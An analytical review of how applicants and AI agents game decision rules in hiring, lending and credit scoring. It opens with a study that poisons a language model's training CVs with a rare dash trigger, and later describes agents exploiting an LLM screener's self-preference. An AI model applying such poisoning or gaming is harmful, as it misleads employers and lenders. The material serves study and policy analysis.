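A large group can change a rule by changing the data that the institution learns from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, using 29,783 CVs from a website for freelancers. They trained a language model on 25,000 of the CVs to label people's IT skills, such as web development. Before training, they put an unusual small dash after every 20 words in some of these CVs and changed their skill labels to the one they wanted the model to assign. After training, they added the dash to the CVs they had held back, to see whether the model would assign that skill.

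It did so consistently after they altered fewer than 125 CVs, or 0.5% of the training data. Changing only the text was harder. The researchers had to add the dash to about 10% of the CVs that already had the chosen label, which was between 1% and 5% of all CVs depending on the skill. This reliably added the skill to the model's list but didn't reliably put it at the top. Small groups were effective because the dash was rare and the model had no other evidence about what it meant. Longer training made the model easier to steer.

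Job applicants would find this harder. Their altered CVs would have to enter the employer's training data, and they usually can't choose the label, such as whether the employer hired them. Borrowers can change their label only by repaying or defaulting. An employer could also remove odd characters before training.

People may also prefer to benefit from a group's efforts without joining it. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, an individual joins only if the group's success exceeds the cost of joining divided by the share of the benefit that outsiders miss. If joining costs 0.1 and outsiders still get 80% of the benefit, the group's success must exceed 0.5 before anyone has a reason to join. A shared agent could avoid this problem, though the experiment didn't test it. If the agent's developer put the same signal in every CV by default, users wouldn't have to decide to join or coordinate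 with anyone.

Shared agents could also help a group by making its members act more consistently. *Sync or Sink* (2025) suggests this because it found that noise in how members carry out a plan can weaken the group's influence. But rival groups can interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when another group was active. Two popular agents that tried to steer the same hiring model might interfere with each other in the same way.

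Applicants whose agents run on the same model may also be harmed by the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 borrowers each have a 5% chance of being refused because of their agent's bad advice. If the agents err independently, about 500 borrowers are refused for this reason in each round of applications, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. If the agents always err together, usually nobody is, but in one round out of 20 all 10,000 are. The average is the same, but a lender that saw the sudden jump in refusals might conclude that the economy had worsened and retrain its rule on misleading data.

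There is little direct evidence on how similar applicants' agents are. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared language models with people in simplified games about a race to develop AI, and found that people varied more and the models followed more extreme policies. In games with three to five players, behaviour also depended on the model and its persona, so applicants would probably behave less uniformly if they used different agents than if they all used the same one.

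Gaming by more applicants can restrain further gaming as well as amplify it. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, point out that a university may not notice a few students who falsely claim to be top of their class, but will start checking if many do. Their model includes both the usual manipulation cost and the harm that applicants do to each other by gaming. Suppose each applicant gains 1 for each unit by which she shifts a feature, and her manipulation cost is the square of the shift. For every other applicant, she also suffers a harm equal to the square of the sum of their two shifts. She would shift the feature by 0.5 if she were alone, but by only about 0.026 if there were ten applicants. All ten would be better off if they agreed to shift it by half that much.

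Hossain and colleagues proved that, under a fixed rule, a contest of this kind has only one equilibrium, which applicants can reach by taking turns making their best response. The proof requires the harm from gaming to be symmetrical between applicants and to grow in a regular way as they game more. It doesn't guarantee that the rule will settle if the institution keeps retraining it.

Researchers have begun to simulate markets with language-model agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines how such agents respond to the rules of matching markets. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) shows that changing who can communicate, or who moves first, can change the outcome even when the agents' preferences and payoffs stay the same. A simulated loan market might therefore produce different outcomes depending on whether applicants' agents could share their results. No published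 simulation yet appears to use language-model agents both as applicants and as a lender, insurer or employer that revises its rule in response.

### How mortgage default models failed

American mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis shows how a rule can fail after behaviour changes around it. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 to subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records. They identified a change in the behaviour of lenders rather than borrowers, with lenders selling more and more of these loans to investors, a practice called securitisation.

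A loan officer who interviews an applicant may learn that the applicant could soon lose her job, or that an appraiser has overvalued the house. Investors who bought loans couldn't verify such information, so they priced the loans using recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Lenders that planned to sell a loan therefore had little reason to find out more. An earlier draft of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig's *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), reports that credit score and relative loan size explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

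Borrowers with the same score therefore became riskier as a group, because lenders were no longer rejecting those who looked bad in person. A model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, and its errors grew as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, for whom a loan officer's judgement had mattered most. When Rajan and colleagues instead tested a model within the earlier period, its average error was close to zero.

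Falling house prices partly caused the later defaults. But about half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for house prices and kept refitting the model to more recent loans. Retraining also corrects a mortgage model more slowly than the theory above implies, because a lender can't learn from defaults until they happen. If agents change how applicants behave every few weeks, a lender may issue many loans under the old rule before it has any evidence of a problem.

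Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the whole explanation. They studied mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016 and found that both logistic regression and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside the training data. The errors persisted after 2008, when the private securitisation studied by Rajan and colleagues had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute them to changes over time in how borrowers' features relate to later events that trigger default. Training on loans from both good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but did little for random forests, the machine-learning method they tested this way. A lender whose model starts to fail may therefore struggle to tell whether applicants are gaming the rule or the economy has changed.

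## What has happened to hiring since applicants began using language models?

Most of the direct evidence on how easy access to AI help affects decision rules comes from hiring. Many applicants began using ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, so researchers can compare employers' choices before and after. The fullest records come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers can't see who has used it.

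### Tailored proposals lost most of their value

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the freelancer had read the job post and understood the task. A proposal copied from an earlier one earned no points for tailoring. They also estimated how large a price cut would improve a freelancer's chances as much as a better proposal.

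The table compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. In the last three rows, the second column covers only applications from late March 2024 onwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications per job that the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Share of applications from freelancers never yet hired on the site | 13% | 21% |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
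| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one more point | $9 | $3 |

Proposals improved, but employers gave much less weight to the differences between them. Galdin and Silbert report that employers valued an improvement of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between proposals, at about $26 before language models and $11 to $15 after, depending on the estimate. The value of each point of score fell more steeply, because scores had also become more spread out. In the abstract, they write that employers were willing to pay for tailoring before language models "but not after", which is a little stronger than these estimates support.

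Employers seem to have valued tailoring because it took effort. Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer's proposals were more tailored when she spent longer on them, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the freelancer hired would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, those that took longer were on average less tailored. This is roughly what Spence's theory predicts when everyone can send a signal with almost no effort.

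The study can't show how much of this was due to AI alone. Only 14% of the later applications used the site's tool, and the researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT elsewhere.

### A simulated market without written signals

The study's most widely quoted result, that employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, comes from a simulation rather than hiring records. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without proposals, so that employers chose by price and a few visible facts, such as a freelancer's reputation and country.

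In the fitted model, visible facts explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers have little else to judge ability by once proposals stop being informative. Able workers also tend to need higher pay, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose mainly on price. Workers who are both able and expensive lose the most, and employers hire them 24% less often.

The market as a whole changes much less. Wages fall by 5% and the share of jobs filled by 1.5%, while the combined gains of workers and employers shrink by about 1%. Employers gain slightly because lower wages more than offset the weaker hires.

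The simulation probably overstates what has happened on the site so far, since real employers still gave tailoring some weight and could message applicants before choosing. The researchers also had no direct measure of workers' ability, so they inferred it from the prices workers asked and the effort they put into proposals. It is unclear from the raw data whether employers now choose more on price. The lowest bidder won 24% of the jobs awarded before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards, but we would also expect a fall when each job attracts twice as many bidders.

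### What one writing tool changed

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the arrival of the site's writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Because only some membership plans included the tool, they could compare freelancers who gained access with those who didn't.

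Using the tool raised a cover letter's overlap with the job post by about 160%. The tool helped weaker writers most. Freelancers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much from access as the average freelancer. Most users made few changes to the tool's letters, and they sent over 75% of them to the employer within a minute.

Before the tool arrived, employers were more likely to start a private chat (a "callback") with freelancers who sent tailored letters. Afterwards, this link weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, became 22% stronger. Employers who had hired recently cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by just over a quarter.

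The link between cover letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but freelancers who still wrote their own probably got less credit for them because employers couldn't tell which letters were written without AI.

The 52% figure comes from comparing the whole market before and after the tool, with no similar market as a control, so it may also reflect OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a month earlier. Tailoring explained little of the variation in callbacks even before the tool, about 0.03%, compared with 0.01% after it. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, in the prices freelancers asked or in what employers paid, but they followed the market for only about five months.

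### Experiments in which researchers knew who was qualified

Marketplace data rarely show whether an employer chose the right person. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright could check evaluators' judgements because they knew which writers had experience. In 2023 they recruited 343 people to write job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Each person first wrote without ChatGPT, then could use it to revise. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing in those fields, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing whether ChatGPT had been available.

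The reported 4% to 9% rise in screening errors combines different measures. Evaluators' uncertainty rose by about 4%, and their errors rose by 8% to 9% on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in small errors. The ordinary average of their squared errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, because evaluators made fewer confident judgements, both right and wrong. With ChatGPT, the share of judgements that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. ChatGPT seems to have reduced evaluators' confidence more than it misled them.

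Evaluators also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for costlier evidence, such as a background check. The average amount rose from about $37 to $39 per applicant.

ChatGPT had the opposite effect on accuracy for writers from non-English-speaking countries. Evaluators' errors in judging them fell relative to errors in judging writers from English-speaking countries, although the difference was clear on only one of the two main measures. ChatGPT helped experts from non-English-speaking countries more than other experts, perhaps because they knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct it.

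Everyone wrote the unaided version first, so some of the improvement in the ChatGPT version may have come from writing a second draft. The writers were also paid participants on a research site, with no job at stake.

The first of two experiments in *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026), a paper accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics, was closer to ordinary recruitment. In spring 2024 the researchers asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and gave a randomly selected group access to ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the chosen company, who didn't know about the experiment, marked each letter and could ask to be put in touch with good candidates.

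ChatGPT raised the marks of students' application letters by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the weakest letters gained the most. It cut grammatical errors by more than a third, but its longer words made the letters harder to read. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, but the gains were mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs. Students had asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, without much success.

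Recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview the students who had used ChatGPT. But the study had only 137 students, so this is weak evidence that using ChatGPT makes no difference. The results are compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of a better interview rating to roughly double the odds. An agent from late 2026 that questions applicants about their experience might also do better on motivation than ChatGPT 3.5 did.

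In the second experiment, 401 recruiters on the research site that Cowgill and colleagues used each judged five of these letters. Some had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Other recruiters knew exactly which letters involved ChatGPT. They didn't mark those letters down, but they rated the best unaided letters higher than the guessing recruiters did.

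This would give strong writers a reason to prove that they worked alone, if they could. But the finding by Abbas Nejad and colleagues rests on only twelve letters, and just two of the best four were written without help. Recruiters who knew nothing about ChatGPT also preferred those two, so they may simply have been better letters.

### Where the findings conflict

The studies found that AI mostly improves weaker writing and that employers then rely on writing less, but their results differ on whether applicants who use it gain anything. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 5%, but the result disappears under slightly weaker assumptions. The Dutch students gained nothing measurable. In an earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, a writing assistant that corrected freelancers' language but didn't write for them led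 to more hires, and employers were no less satisfied.

One explanation is that correcting errors makes a good worker easier to recognise, while generating text makes weak and strong workers look alike. The applicants also differed in their English. Only about a fifth of the freelancers in the earlier experiment came from English-speaking countries, while the Dutch students had all studied in English and already made few mistakes. That fits Cowgill and colleagues' finding that AI help can make applicants from non-English-speaking countries easier to judge.

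The two Freelancer.com studies also seem to conflict over editing. Galdin and Silbert found that AI-written proposals were less tailored to the job post when freelancers spent longer on them. Cui and colleagues found that the same freelancer was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing an AI draft. Both could be true if people replace phrases that echo the job post with something more persuasive. But freelancers may also edit more when they already have a good chance of getting the job, so the second finding doesn't show that editing improves their chances.

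The simulation's 5% fall in wages is harder to reconcile with the stable pay that Cui and colleagues observed. But tailoring had lost only part of its influence during their study, and employers could turn to reputation. Who gets hired can also change while the totals stay stable. In the simulation, the share of jobs filled hardly changes, but the kinds of workers hired change a great deal.

### When an AI model reads the CV as well

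Employers also use language models to screen applications, and these models tend to favour text like their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI became common. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write new versions, then asked models to compare each new version with the original and with other models' versions.

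Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On a scale where zero means no bias, the larger models scored between 67% and 82%. An earlier summary by Xu and colleagues, published at a 2025 conference on AI ethics, gave a range of 68% to 92%. The results were less consistent when models compared their own text with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69% against Llama 3.3 and 28% against GPT-4o, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own text.

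The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. If 20% of the people who wrote their own CVs were shortlisted, 25% to 32% of those who used the employer's model would be. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

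An applicant's agent could exploit this by finding out which model an employer uses and rewriting the CV with it. This would be pure gaming, since only the CV's style would change. Nobody has yet measured the advantage in a real employer's system, and the models in the study are now old. But when Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the Dutch students' letters, it consistently gave higher marks to the ones it had helped to write, without being told which they were.

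Employers can reduce the bias against human-written CVs fairly easily. Xu and colleagues told the screening model to ignore where a CV came from, or had it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. These measures cut the bias by 17% to 63%.

Using AI to match jobseekers with employers can also change who applies. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that a person would do it or told nothing.

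### Rewriting everyone's CV

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, propose that employers use AI to rewrite every CV they receive, then score both versions and consider the two together. Applicants who couldn't afford a good model, or didn't know how to use one, would then get some of the help that other applicants already have.

Their tests show why access to more expensive models matters. They took 50 CVs from people in the right occupation for a product manager's job and 50 from people in other occupations, then scored them with open-source screening software. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the unqualified CVs, they scored about as well as the original qualified ones. Rewriting with cheaper models made little difference to the scores.

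In their model, rewriting changes a CV's style but not its facts. Suppose a CV's score is its points for qualifications plus up to 25 points for style, and unqualified applicants get at most 54 points for qualifications. They can score no more than 79, so a cut-off of 80 rejects them all, however good their AI is. A qualified applicant with 60 points needs 20 more for style. A good language model gets her between 15 and 25 at random, so she has a 50% chance of reaching the cut-off. An equally qualified applicant without AI, whose plain writing gets 10 points for style, scores 70 and always fails.

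The table shows what happens if the employer uses an equally good model, counts only the highest score and gets an independent result from each rewrite.

| Rewrites by the employer | Chance of acceptance without own AI | Chance of acceptance with own AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 94% |

One rewrite by the employer halves the gap between groups and lets in more of the qualified applicants without admitting anyone unqualified. Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of rewrites grows. In their tests on real CVs, the scheme also improved fairness and accuracy. However, a second rewrite by the same model changed scores very little in their tests, so applicants who had already used a good model would probably gain less from the employer's rewrite than the table suggests.

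The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the employer can't improve the scoring software and can only choose the cut-off. It also assumes that the employer wants to avoid hiring any unqualified person, even if that means missing many qualified ones. Finally, it assumes that applicants' agents don't change the facts, since rewriting a CV that lists an invented job only improves how the false claim is presented.

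The scheme also discards any information in an applicant's writing style. That makes sense if style mostly reflects which AI an applicant can afford, but on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, workers who wrote carefully were more likely to finish the job. An employer that still wanted this kind of evidence would need another way to get it, such as a supervised task.

The two-ticket scheme might also reduce the effect of screening models' preference for their own text. If the employer rewrote every CV with the model that does the screening, all applicants would have a version in the style that model favours. This is an inference, because Cohen and colleagues used a simpler scoring program and did not test for that bias.

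### More applications and less trust in them

The number of applications per job on Freelancer.com more than doubled between the two periods that Galdin and Silbert compared, although employers posted jobs at about the same rate. More freelancers applied, and each sent slightly more applications. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers now receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The site's writing tool may not be the main cause, since Cui and colleagues saw no large increase just after the site introduced it. This is possibly because the site limits how many applications each member can send in a month.

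The best-known figure for ordinary jobs comes from LinkedIn, which reported in 2025 that applications had risen by 45% in a year. The figure doesn't separate the effect of generative AI, which many people blame for the rise, from the effects of a weaker job market or easier application forms.

By making writing easier, language models can increase the number of job posts as well as applications. In a large field experiment on another online labour market, Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires didn't rise. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the text was more generic, so jobseekers wasted time on these posts.

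Employers who receive more applications and less informative letters have good reason to look for other signals. The clearest measured shift is on Freelancer.com, where employers gave more weight to the reviews of past work shown beside each application. This is harder on newcomers, who had no reviews and sent about a fifth of the applications in the later period. School leavers and career changers would face the same problem if employers elsewhere made the same shift. Employers might also rely more on referrals from current employees, which would favour people with connections, but none of these studies measured whether they do.

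Cowgill and colleagues asked recruiters what they would prefer to written text, and the most common answer was an interview. For more valuable jobs, Galdin suggests live tests, or paying someone to do the first tenth of a project before offering the rest. Interviews and tests are harder to fake only if applicants answer without an agent's help. Employers may need identity checks to confirm this.

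Extra screening isn't always worthwhile. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a costly screening rule selects exactly the same people as ranking applicants on facts the employer can already see, so dropping the rule saves money and effort.

Some employers now use AI to interview applicants, and an applicant's choice of interviewer can become a signal. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. They used the applicants' choices, the hiring decisions and data on how long people stayed in the job to model what the choice reveals.

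Applicants in the model choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. If the employer ignores this, it hires more people, including more poor matches. If the employer takes the choice into account without applicants realising, it hires more accurately, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. Once applicants also understand what their choice reveals, employers and strong applicants still gain slightly, but weak applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Combining human and AI interviews gave the best overall results.

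These comparisons of who gains come from the model, not directly from the experiment. They also suggest that the advantage an employer gets from secretly interpreting an applicant's choice of interviewer may not last. An agent that advised thousands of applicants on that choice would soon have reason to consider how employers interpret it.

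## What does the history of credit repair show about paid score gaming?

The hiring studies cover only a few years and ended while employers were still adapting. Credit repair companies, which charge people to improve their credit records, have operated across the United States since the 1980s, so lenders, credit bureaus and lawmakers have had much longer to respond.

### A deadline that erased true entries

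The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets Americans dispute entries in their credit files. The credit bureau must ask the lender or other business that supplied the entry whether it is correct. The bureau must delete any disputed entry it can't confirm within a reasonable time, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took to be 30 days in most cases. The rule protects people from debts nobody can substantiate, but it also erases true entries when the supplier is slow to answer.

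*A Legislative Framework for Reducing Fraud in the Credit Repair Industry* (Nehf, 1992) describes how credit repair organisations, often called credit clinics, exploited this by sending the three national bureaus letters disputing almost every item in a client's file, including items the client knew were correct. With enough letters, the bureaus missed the deadline for some investigations and deleted the entries.

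Suppose a client has ten true late payments on file, and creditors miss the deadline for one dispute in ten. One round of dispute letters then removes one entry on average. If the bureau investigated the remaining disputes again every month, almost half of the entries would be gone after six months. Bureaus limited this by refusing to reopen a settled dispute unless the client sent new evidence.

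Many deletions were temporary, because the bureau could restore an entry once the creditor confirmed it. But a lender reads the file only when someone applies, so a client who applied during the few weeks when the entry was missing could get a 30-year mortgage.

Clinics also negotiated with creditors, offering full or partial payment of a debt if the creditor withdrew the negative entry. This didn't require any false statements, and the National Consumer Law Center, a respected consumer group, endorsed it. But it hid an accurate fact about the borrower from the next lender, and other borrowers may bear part of the cost.

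A letter disputing an error can look identical to one that misrepresents a true entry. The bureau can tell them apart only by investigating, and the clinics were trying to send it more letters than it could investigate.

### Clinics that cheated their clients

Many clinics also deceived the people who paid them. They promised to remove any bad entry, charged several hundred dollars, and refused refunds or vanished when nothing changed. Credit-Rite, one of the most notorious, had collected more than $2 million from 9,000 people by 1987. After an FBI investigation, its main managers went to prison for seven years. In 1988, informal surveys by two of the largest credit bureaus found that at least half of all clinics moved or closed within a year, often before the authorities noticed a pattern of complaints.

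The bureaus tried to ignore the clinics' letters. The FTC accepted that a letter disputing everything without giving reasons, or a batch of letters in similar formats, might be frivolous, in which case the bureau didn't have to investigate. But someone still had to compare each letter with the consumer's file to decide whether it was frivolous. At least one court also held that a third party could dispute entries on a consumer's behalf if it had the consumer's written power of attorney and adequate identification.

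More than 30 states had passed laws on credit repair by the time Nehf wrote, and Georgia had banned it outright. State officials struggled to enforce these laws against out-of-state companies that advertised toll-free numbers, so Nehf argued for a federal law.

### What Congress banned in 1996

Congress responded with the *Credit Repair Organizations Act* (1996). It covers almost anyone who takes payment to improve a consumer's credit record, with exceptions for banks, credit unions and some non-profits. It forbids making untrue or misleading statements about a consumer's creditworthiness to bureaus and lenders, or advising the consumer to make them. Companies may not take any payment for a service until they have fully performed it. They must also tell clients in writing that nobody has a right to remove accurate, current and verifiable information, and that clients can dispute errors themselves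 for free.

The Act also bans changing a consumer's identification to hide an accurate bad record. Sellers had been telling people to get an employer identification number, which has nine digits like a Social Security number, and apply for credit with it. A bureau might then open a new, empty file. This scheme, called file segregation, could hide every bad entry at once without disputing any of them.

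The ban on advance payment makes it harder for a company to collect its fees and disappear. It is less clear when a company has "fully performed" a service, since it could define the service as sending the letters, whether or not they worked. Many companies bill monthly for work they say they have already done. Those advertising on the personal finance site Money in February 2026 charged about $69 to $149 a month, plus a first fee of up to $195.

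A separate federal rule on telemarketing is stricter. Sellers can't charge until they show the client a credit report, issued more than six months after the promised improvement, that proves it happened. The six-month wait addresses deletions that don't last. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the companies behind Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, two of the largest brands, for charging too early. A federal court ruled against them in March 2023, and the settlement that August included a $2.7 billion judgment. The bureau later arranged to pay $1.8 billion to 4.3 million customers, about $420 each. This was the largest case in the industry's history, and it concerned when the companies charged their customers rather than whether they had misled lenders.

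In 1996 Congress also wrote the 30-day limit for handling disputes into the statute and barred bureaus from restoring a deleted entry unless the supplier certified that it was accurate. The certification rule helped people whose errors kept returning. It may also have made it easier to keep a true entry off the file, because a creditor that had ignored one inquiry now had to certify the entry to get it restored.

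### Why people with real errors paid for help

Credit repair clinics would have found fewer customers if credit files had been accurate and easy to correct. Nehf cites a study of 1,500 credit reports that found serious errors in up to 43%. The credit bureaus' trade association said fewer than 0.5% of reports contained mistakes.

Dispute outcomes can't show which figure was closer. According to one consumer advocate, nine million people asked about their files in 1988 and three million got corrections. But some of those corrections may have removed true entries that nobody confirmed in time. TRW, one of the three national bureaus, said only 2% of its disputes led to a change. That figure may understate errors, because bureaus often just asked the creditor again and accepted the same answer.

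A 2013 FTC study provided better evidence. About 1,000 people reviewed their credit reports with help, and one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. By then the bureaus handled most disputes through an automated system that reduced a consumer's explanation to a short code, and they often didn't send supporting documents to the creditor.

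Nehf argued that demand for clinics would shrink if Congress made the law easier to use. In 1992 consumers had no legal right to a copy of their credit report and often paid $10 to $20 to learn what was in it. Congress gave them free annual reports in 2003, but Lexington Law and its competitors went on to sign up millions of customers. Easier access was evidently not enough, because some people still wanted help with a slow process and others wanted to remove entries that an honest dispute could not remove.

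### Renting a stranger's good record

Credit repair companies later found a way to add good entries instead of removing bad ones, using authorised users. An authorised user is someone who may use another person's credit card without being liable for the debt. When a cardholder adds an authorised user, the account's whole history usually appears on the user's credit file, even if the account was opened many years earlier.

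*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how companies sold this history to strangers from 2007 onward. A buyer paid $1,000 to $2,000, and the cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer didn't receive the card or its number, so they couldn't charge anything to the account. Brokers looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with credit limits above $50,000.

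An anti-discrimination rule made this hard to stop. In the early 1970s many married women couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in the husband's name. Regulation B therefore required lenders to report accounts that a spouse was authorised to use, and to consider that history when the spouse applied for credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses, so a scoring company couldn't ignore strangers on an account without also ignoring spouses.

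The regulation allowed lenders to report every authorised user, married or not, but didn't require it, according to the official commentary reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting*. Lenders could have marked which users were spouses, but they had little reason to change their systems for the benefit of other lenders. ProSight, writing for the finance industry, notes that a lender that accepts spouses as authorised users may not refuse other people. It also considers renting an account technically legal but says it often amounts to fraud by the borrower.

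### Who gained most from a rented account

Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimated how much a rented account could raise a credit score. They added a simulated card to each of 232,467 credit records from June 2003. The card was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model they had built to imitate commercial scoring models.

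The model ranks people from 0 to 100, so a quarter of the sample scores 25 or lower. One point equals roughly five FICO points. The table uses Avery and colleagues' published estimates for people at different starting scores.

| Starting score | Average change | Rough change in FICO points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +10.2 | +51 |
| 24 | +4.5 | +23 |
| 43 | +12.7 | +64 |
| 61 | +10.5 | +52 |
| 80 | +4.6 | +23 |
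| 94 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 100 | −1.5 | −8 |

The average gain across the sample was 6.9 points, or about 35 on the FICO scale. Gains peaked at starting scores near 43, probably because people with short records tended to start around there. Those whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, equivalent to more than 100 FICO points. The losses at the top occurred mainly because such models use different formulas for different kinds of borrower, and an extra account can move someone to a less favourable formula.

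A rented account did less for people with bad records, the clinics' traditional customers, than for people with few accounts, because a stranger's history fills a gap in a record more easily than it outweighs missed payments. Among subprime borrowers (those in the lowest score band) who had no more than two accounts of their own, the simulated card lifted half into a higher band. Among those with two or more recent delinquencies, it lifted only 8%.

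These figures are close to an upper limit, because Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account. They couldn't tell how many people rented accounts. SentiLink has since estimated that people have bought about 600,000 authorised-user accounts through at least 112 sizeable marketplaces or brokers. It estimates an average of two accounts per buyer, which would mean about 300,000 buyers. SentiLink sells fraud detection to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

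### The scoring companies' response

FICO said in 2007 that the next version of its score would ignore authorised-user accounts, but the following year it decided to count them with less weight. VantageScore, a rival score, left them out. But a new formula protects only the lenders that adopt it, and for many years Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, required older FICO versions. Someone renting an account to get a mortgage could therefore still benefit long after FICO had changed its formula.

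Dropping these accounts discards some real information. Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them and measured how well it separated people who later repaid from those who didn't, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The result fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 for the whole sample, but from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts. Lenders know least about this group, so the information was most useful for the same people who could gain most by renting accounts. The records date from before the trade in rented accounts grew rapidly, so the test mostly covers genuine family arrangements.

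Even family arrangements can mislead lenders. Money (2026) reports a study by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison that used 16 years of credit data to follow young adults whose relatives had added them to a credit card. This raised their starting scores by 22 to 42 points. They were 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage, but also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had the same initial score without such help. For those who gained a long credit history from the relative's card, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

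The two studies are compatible. A parent's good record may help predict how a child will repay, but less well than the child's own record would, and a score that treats the two records alike will be too high. A stranger's record should be even less predictive, because the stranger has no reason to help if the borrower runs into trouble.

The researchers also estimated that a 30-point advantage saves about $13,265 in interest on a $350,000 mortgage over 30 years. A borrower with that mortgage who rented an account for $2,000 and gained 30 points would save more than six times the fee.

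### When the rule sets the price of gaming

Most models of strategic classification take the manipulation cost as given. Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, treat it as a price that sellers set after seeing the decision rule. Their main example is test preparation, which students buy because colleges look at test scores. In the model, each feature has one seller, and applicants below the cut-off buy whatever gets them over it most cheaply, if they can afford it.

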